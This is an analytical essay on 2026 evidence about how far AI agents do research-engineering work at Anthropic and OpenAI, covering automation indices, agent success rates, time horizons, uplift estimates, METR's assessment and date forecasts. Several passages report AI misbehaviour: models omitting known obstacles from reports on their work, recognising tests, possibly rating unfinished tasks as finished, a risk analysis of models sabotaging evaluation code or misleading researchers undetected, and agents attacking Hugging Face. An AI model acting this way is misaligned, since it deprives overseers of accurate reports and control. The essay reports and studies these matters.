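In September 2026 Anthropic published a more useful measure, which classifies research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic calls this automation level 4, which closely matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

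In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Much of an engineer's debugging work looks like this, and here the engineer only had to make the final decision. Infobae reports that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously (level 5 on Epoch AI's scale).

The index weights tasks by human working time, so doing many short tasks can't inflate it. For example, if Claude led 90 one-hour tasks and people led ten tasks of 26 hours each, Claude would have led 90% of the tasks but only 26% of the work.

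Even by this measure, handing over 26% of the work doesn't replace 26% of the jobs, because people still have to supervise it. If supervising a task takes a fifth as long as doing it, the handover frees about 21% of people's time. Claude also saves time on tasks that it doesn't lead. The Random Archivist writes in the newsletter article *2027* that AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the tasks Anthropic measured.

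The large number of shared tasks may help explain why the index rose so fast. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks, a modest improvement could have moved many of them past the index's threshold at once. The shift from supervised to unsupervised work could be just as sudden, but people would first have to trust results that nobody had checked.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude also supplied some of the ratings. A model may rate a task as finished when it only looks finished. If the ratings were equally generous in February and August, the true share would be below 26%, but Claude would still have taken on much more of the work. That conclusion would be wrong only if generous ratings accounted for almost the whole rise.

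The index is still better evidence than what Anthropic had offered earlier in the year. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with Anthropic's claim, partly because of its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress, which an index of tasks could provide.

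### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI publishes success rates for tasks that its researchers hand to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varies even more by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives OpenAI's rates for several kinds of work between August and October. The Russian technology site iXBT adds two more in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table combines these rates with the three that OpenAI highlights.

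| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents did best at tasks that mainly involved reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building things that other work depends on. Most of the research code an engineer writes falls in the lower half of the table, so the overall success rates are too high an estimate of how agents do on that work.

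OpenAI said in September that it uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, so the data cover engineers too.

Leaving out uncertain cases could change the success rate a great deal. Suppose the classifier marks 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain, and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if every uncertain task failed, to 62%, if every one succeeded. Silent bugs would probably be in the uncertain group or, worse, among the successes.

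In the September data, people stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They may have made a one-line correction or supplied a new plan, which would have very different implications for an engineer's job.

An agent that usually fails can still save an engineer time. Suppose a task takes an engineer six hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and the engineer redoes the failures by hand, the average time is 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours. That is a saving of 18%, but the engineer is still needed to redo the failures.

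Success rates at different companies can't be compared directly. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's essay, reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, a gain of 50 percentage points. The 76% rate is more than twice OpenAI's October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks, although Anthropic's figure is five months older. The most likely explanation is that the companies define tasks and success differently, since their best models score about the same on most public tests.

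OpenAI also has evidence about debugging that doesn't depend on a classifier. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical-support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

Agents therefore seem to have taken over a real part of the engineers' work, probably dealing with visible faults, because people ask for help when a run crashes or a machine won't start.

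Agents' running time has grown much faster than their success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, the average researcher used 5.7 agent-workdays a day, 11 times as many as in May. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at the busiest point of the day, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Agents can run all day without producing anything that people keep. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace.

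### Task lengths at work and on benchmarks

Success falls as tasks get longer, so OpenAI's data can give a time horizon for real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the data to calculate his 16-minute horizon for an 80% chance of success at OpenAI. His nine-minute horizon for Google comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

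Naam compares these figures with projections from benchmarks. One method uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which each five-point gain has corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Naam finds that this method overestimates the real horizon 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, which implies projections of between six and nine hours. Other projections are much longer. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that the strongest available models can finish tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. The original AI 2027 scenario projected that AI would by now finish tasks that take several months.

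OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 16 minutes. The two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. Drawing the line in METR's formula through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's estimate, but the exact agreement is partly luck. He worked from OpenAI's charts and raised the result to allow for tasks that failed through no fault of the agent. The calculation here makes no such allowance, and it extends the line far below the two-hour tasks at which the data begin. The 80% horizon would be 24 minutes if the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, and under ten minutes if it had been 37%, because a flatter line reaches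 80% at a shorter task length.

Naam also argues that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening, but that depends heavily on the success rate used. On these figures, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, far slower than any recent benchmark trend. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the roughly four months on METR's tasks. The data also support the 50% horizon much better, because it lies near the two-to-four-hour tasks. But it is still only about an eighteenth of the 40 hours that GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached on METR's new tasks.

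The 80% horizon may have grown so slowly because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher may make a vague request or ask for something impossible, or the agent's tools may break. If 15% of tasks failed for such reasons, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On the curve worked out earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, that would cut the 80% horizon by 75%, but the 50% horizon by only about 30%.

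Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he reports that none of his overall conclusions change much under other assumptions. But the calculation shows how sensitive the 80% figure is to this adjustment. If vague or impossible requests were more common than he allowed for, 16 minutes would greatly understate what the agents could do with clear instructions.

That would not necessarily make it too low as a measure of replacement. Engineers also receive vague requests, and part of their job is to work out what the researcher wants. An agent that needs a precise specification leaves that part to someone else. Impossible tasks and broken tools are different because they would stop an engineer too.

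Another reason for the gap is that METR times newcomers to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might then count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. But a company deciding whether it needs its engineers would compare agents with those engineers, so their shorter times are the right ones to use.

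The choice of tasks could distort the results in either direction. OpenAI says its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. If people delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the success rates will understate the improvement. But researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect agents to get badly wrong, so the success rates could overstate how well agents would do across all research tasks.

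Naam is right that records of real work should count for more than benchmark horizons when judging whether agents can replace engineers today. His case for slow future progress is weaker because it relies on a few months of data, from June to October, on OpenAI's 80% horizon, the most fragile figure available.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI also tests its models on research engineering before releasing them. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, making it the company's first publicly released model to receive that rating. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it, did not reach that level.

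OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, set the High level at a model that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. A model could meet this definition and still need a researcher to direct it. OpenAI's internal poll of 28 researchers follows the definition closely.

The blogger TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests.

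| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, using their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a particular task, within limits on time and computing power |
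| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data, for ranking against reference solutions |

Of the five tests, the debugging test is closest to the work discussed here, because the faults come from the company's own experiments. But, as in SilentTrain Bench, the model is told from the start that something is wrong. In the other four tests, the model has to improve a number, and agents were already good at such tasks.

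Astra's changes cut NanoGPT's training time by 43% on average, and Sol's cut it by 15%, according to The Random Archivist. The two models are much closer on ordinary programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on Cognition's coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. General coding tests can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does research engineering.

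TheZvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. He thinks the five tests don't give a full picture on their own but are adequate when combined with experience of using the model inside OpenAI. He also wishes the company had been more curious about scores that fell.

In OpenAI's safety tests, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is a serious fault in a replacement for an engineer, because a researcher who isn't told that half the data failed to load will misread the result. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to its behaviour at work.

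OpenAI has another reason to keep people checking research code. In its safety analysis, it considers the risk that a model might alter evaluation code, introduce security weaknesses into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Such actions could look like ordinary work and get past both automated checks and human review. A company that takes this risk seriously might keep engineers as reviewers even after its agents can do all the implementation.

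### What staff would give up, and whether companies still hire

OpenAI came close to testing employer preference directly when it asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

An Automated Coder would require the company to prefer losing all of its software engineers to losing the agents, so 40% is well short of that. The 40% figure may also overstate how many people the agents could replace permanently. A team would presumably give up its least essential members first, and it could put up with problems for three months that would be intolerable after a year. The question was also hypothetical, so no team had to act on its answer.

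The answer also implies a modest uplift. If 60 people with the best agents are worth as much as 100 without them, and output is proportional to staff, the agents multiply each person's output by 100/60, or about 1.7. The true figure would be lower if computing power limits the team, because losing 40% of its staff would then reduce its output by less than 40%. It would be higher if respondents compared the best agents with older ones rather than with no agents.

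Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number when they estimated their output directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. The companies, models and dates differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the difference in the questions. The 1.7 figure is much closer to the gains researchers have measured in developers' output.

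Agents are also expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from about $600 in mid-August. The October rate is $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

High spending on AI agents could help protect engineers' jobs. Suppose an engineer who costs $500,000 a year directs agents that cost $6 million and produce work worth the same amount. The engineer pays for themselves by making that work about 8% more valuable, for example by catching a faulty experiment before the company builds on it. If the agents cost $600,000 and produced work worth that much, the engineer would have to make it about 83% more valuable. Dismissing engineers therefore saves relatively less as spending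 on agents grows, but this protects their jobs only while the agents still benefit from being checked.

OpenAI was still adding research staff in at least one area during 2026. Recorded human work on safety and alignment, which aims to keep AI systems under control and doing what people intend, rose 77% between January and September. The increase came from new hires and from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

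This hiring is only weak evidence about demand for research engineers, because it combines several jobs in one part of one company. OpenAI could be recruiting for safety work while needing fewer people to implement other experiments. The hiring is also weak evidence about demand for beginners, and The Information's report of scarce internships is a worse sign for them. If agents take over beginners' usual tasks, companies could hire fewer beginners but still need experienced engineers to direct and check the agents.

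## Whether faster coding has made AI research faster

If AI could do all the implementation, research ought to speed up until something else limited it. If a company's agents write nearly all its code but its models improve no faster than before, it has probably automated less of the work than it appears to have. Faster research is weaker evidence that AI has replaced engineers, because research can speed up a great deal while every engineer keeps their job.

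Even if AI fully automated coding, outsiders might see only a modest speedup in research. Suppose implementation takes half of a research team's hours, AI reduces that to zero, and each project still needs as much reading, planning and discussion as before. The team can then take on twice as many projects, but it has to run them on the same processors. By a common rule of thumb, explained below, doubling labour without adding computing power makes research only about 1.46 times as fast.

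### From eight times the code to research 1.8 times as fast

The most discussed evidence is the amount of code merged per contributor at Anthropic. It was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the true gain.

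Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and combines them in a standard economic formula known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^α × (other work)^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the amount of other work they do stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. AI is then as useful to them as doing all their work, including meetings, 2.83 times as fast.

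The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which is economists' measure of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The elasticity is 1 in Cobb-Douglas. It is near zero for things that people need in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes, and high for things that can replace each other. Kwa varied the elasticity and found that his answer hardly changed. The table shows his model's results for four elasticities, assuming researchers divide their time as productively as they can.

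| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on coding on something else, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extraordinarily fast. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel out.

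Kwa thinks Anthropic's coding speed-up is below 23 times, which rules out elasticities under 0.5. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for the stages of ordinary software production. Their elasticity isn't quite the same quantity as Kwa's, but the gap is worryingly large. Either AI research depends less on its slowest step than ordinary software does, or much of Anthropic's new code is worth less than its old code.

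Kwa's second step accounts for computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research treats the speed of research as proportional to labour^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the speed of research, uplift would have to reach 3.5.

The result is sensitive to the exponent on labour. The acceleration would be 1.5 with an exponent of 0.4 and 2.1 with an exponent of 0.7. The formula also lets extra labour make up for scarce processors without limit, which exaggerates what fast coding can do for long training runs. On the other hand, it leaves out the computing power that engineers save by catching bugs before starting a run.

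### Why the extra code may be worth less

AI tends to write more lines of code than people do for the same task. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. Their finished changes were 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code for a given task has become longer by the same factor, the increase in output after adjusting for length is 8/1.83, or 4.4 times. Uplift then falls to about 2.1 and research acceleration to about 1.5.

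That correction comes from ten people using models from early 2025, and Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, the company's code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times that level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. The newer models did not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so wordiness probably did not cause the later growth. Kwa concedes that code could also get longer because researchers no longer have time to read it.

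Some of the code may be for barely useful extras that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa says his colleagues at METR produce a lot of code like this. He argues that its value can't be close to zero, because a researcher who can produce it 25 times as fast, and still thinks it worth the time, must value it at least 4% as much as the same amount of ordinary code. This assumes that researchers judge the value of their time well. They may write more code because it has become fun, and developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI was saving them time.

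AI probably also helps least with the code that matters most. Kwa tried a version of the model in which, when AI lets researchers write routine code 27 times as fast, it lets them write critical code only three times as fast. This lowered uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. Adding the correction for wordiness brings it close to 2.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the code is for research. The company's average covers everyone who contributed code in the past year, including some people who build products such as Claude Code. If product teams account for most of the increase, research has gained less than the average suggests.

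The next table applies different assumptions to the same eightfold increase, using the simple formula and holding computing power constant. The fourth row is based on an objection from Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the remaining code might have very little value.

| Assumption | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Research acceleration |
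|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth what it used to be | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AI code is 2.57 times as wordy | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half the rest is nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Coding was only 30% of research | 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree and that only Claude had checked his mathematics. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise the total. The calculation can't settle whether uplift is above or below 2. But it makes a claim of no gain hard to defend, since eight times the code would have to be almost entirely padding, and it falls far short of supporting a tenfold gain.

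### What Anthropic's staff estimate

Anthropic's staff have reported gains of that size. LessWrong user wunan cites a company document from November 2025 in which heavy users of the tools reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. The median was about 4x in the March 2026 poll on Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold estimate from October was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

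| Model staff were using | Estimated uplift | Research acceleration by Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Best tools in November 2025 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 | 2.7 |
| Newest internal model in October 2026 | About 12 | 3.9 |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold uplift to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have all its technical staff do four hours of work every hour, without tiring. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the company's AI was that useful.

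The October figure is even less reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them. The rise from 2 to 12 is more informative than either number, because if there had been no real increase, respondents would have to have become much worse at judging their own productivity.

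### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured the speed of progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. The records covered training methods, computing power, headcount, merged code, spending on agents, and test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time positions. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

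METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index as its main measure. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

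It is hard to tell faster growth from a single jump with only one year of data. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9. The year's gain is 19 points, or 1.9 times the old rate, but the next year's gain could be 10 again. TheZvi says that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, which would be Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and including the newest results raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that the company had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

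The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier numbers were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is the company catching up.

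Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. If AI assistance reliably doubled the speed of research, we would expect a clearer effect at a company that relies on it so heavily.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than METR would like. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw.

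METR's team had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because progress depends heavily on computing power and gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Most members changed their minds after seeing the internal data. Their initial doubt makes it less likely that they found a doubling because they were looking for one, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

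METR is confident that Anthropic's training runs had not been growing faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and the public evidence can't reduce that uncertainty.

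Roughly doubling the overall rate of progress takes more than a doubling in research speed if larger training runs keep contributing the same amount. Suppose those runs supplied half of the earlier gains. The contribution from better methods must then have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 times the earlier overall rate, so the research behind them ran 2.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, that would take an uplift of 6.5, which is far above Kwa's estimates.

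A likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic also gave its researchers more processors. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to expand the computing power for their experiments in proportion. If productivity and computing power had both grown 2.8-fold, research would be 2.8 times as fast, since the two exponents add up to 1. An uplift of 2.8, almost exactly Kwa's uncorrected figure, would then be enough to produce that speed.

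Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% after counting the growth in computing power for experiments. In the same example, an uplift of 2.8 without the extra processors would have made research about 1.76 times as fast, which is 42% of the increase from 1 to 2.8. METR's finding about training runs doesn't refute his estimate, because a company can use many more processors for experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

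Whether 42% or 80% is the better answer depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the processors because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI indirectly caused some of the speedup from the processors. But 42% is more useful for the question of replacing engineers, because processors speed up research without doing any of the engineers' work.

New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI linked the faster growth it found up to April 2026 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have developed the training method behind these models without much help from AI. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result, because the first ones came out during the earlier period METR used for comparison.

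### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Faster research produces better AI, which could make research faster still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of this feedback and whether it could become strong enough to sustain itself. That depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

For example, suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation takes twice as much research to develop, it will take a third longer to arrive than the last one, and progress will slow down despite the help. If it takes only 1.2 times as much research, it will arrive in four fifths of the time, and progress will keep speeding up.

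METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Anthropic redacted the analysis, but the assessment still led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

Forecasters who choose an earlier date because AI speeds up research risk counting that speed-up twice. The recent four-month doubling time for METR's time horizon comes from models that companies built with AI's help, so it already includes any speed-up so far. A date earlier than that trend implies is justified only if the speed-up keeps growing.

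### Faster research with the engineers still at work

METR's most important finding for forecasting replacement is that Anthropic's staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work contributing much less. This fits Anthropic's index, in which Claude led only about a quarter of the research work in August. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

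Even if research at Anthropic has doubled in speed, engineers were still specifying the work, checking it and making the decisions. Some of the gain may also have come from extra processors and from AI's help with work other than implementation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defends the redactions because he says the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions let Anthropic decide what people could learn about its progress when it was about to sell shares to the public.

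Anthropic had already disclosed less in public than in private. Its public August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

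Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has, though she did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Tadepalli's argument is directly relevant to the second condition. Neither condition concerns staffing, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without laying off any engineers.

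McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", but it had apparently not done so by early December. On 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future".

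Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify either step. If Anthropic does both, its scores may rise more slowly in 2027 even as its agents get better at engineering. A slower rise in the index would then be poor evidence that engineers' jobs are safe.

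## Models that forecast a date

Forecasting models turn evidence like this into a date. The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known ones, and since April 2025 its forecasters have moved their dates for automated coding by years, first later and then earlier. A few judgements account for most of that movement, and simple arithmetic shows how much each one affects the date.

### From a time horizon to a date

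In the project's original method, the forecaster chooses the time horizon at which AI could take over the coding, estimates how fast AI's horizon doubles, decides whether later doublings will be faster, and allows for AI speeding up its own development.

Lifland and Jurkovic used this method in April 2025 to forecast when the Superhuman Coder would arrive. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of a month and a half. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of six months on a company's real work, which he translated into ten years on METR's tasks because they are easier than real work of the same length. Ten years of work is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16 doublings.

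Lifland gave a 45% probability and Jurkovic a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. The table applies this curve and, separately, a constant doubling time to their central values, assuming no help from AI.

| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
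|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The simulation then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also shortened the remaining time to account for AI helping with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, although one required a horizon 80 times as long as the other.

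Naam's finding that agents have much shorter horizons on real work doesn't by itself imply later dates. The 16-minute horizon he gives for work at OpenAI would have to double about 12 times to reach six months, which is about as many doublings as Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon on METR's tasks needs to reach ten years. The dates would be later if the horizon on real work also grew more slowly, as he argues it does.

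In December 2025 the project replaced its 2025 models with the AI Futures Model. The new model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better software. More effective compute makes AI better at coding, which speeds up research. That research improves the software, which raises effective compute again. The forecast date is still when AI reaches the required time horizon. The AI Futures Project reported that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

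### Different curves through the same data

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined that year's model and its code and found the basic structure hard to justify. The simulation fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had wide error bars. It also assumed that the previous year's fast growth would continue, when it could have been temporary. titotal also complained that the forecasters had barely tested the model against real data and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code.

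The biggest problem is the curve with shrinking doubling times, because choosing it almost determines the forecast date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, however little AI could do at the start. If the best AI in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, it would have reached ten-year tasks on this curve less than four months later than an AI that started at 15-minute tasks.

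METR's data could not show which curve was right, because several fitted it closely. titotal drew one that reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and another that reached a horizon of only a few months by then. Another year of data hasn't resolved this. A constant doubling time predicted an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours in March 2026, and a shrinking one predicted 1.9 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, which is longer than either curve predicted but is little help in choosing between them.

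Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He accepted some of its points but disagreed about method. The forecasters replied that a Superhuman Coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility and challenged their critics to build something better. They first said the critique would not move their overall median much, then added that it might.

Lifland had also revised his models after earlier feedback. His median moved from 2027 to 2029 with the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 with the "benchmarks and gaps" method. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

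Lifland's own forecast was later than his models' from the start, because he expected the models to contain undiscovered mistakes. In April 2025 he put the Superhuman Coder in 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the model's December 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's fuller notes on its August 2026 update.

### A model without time horizons

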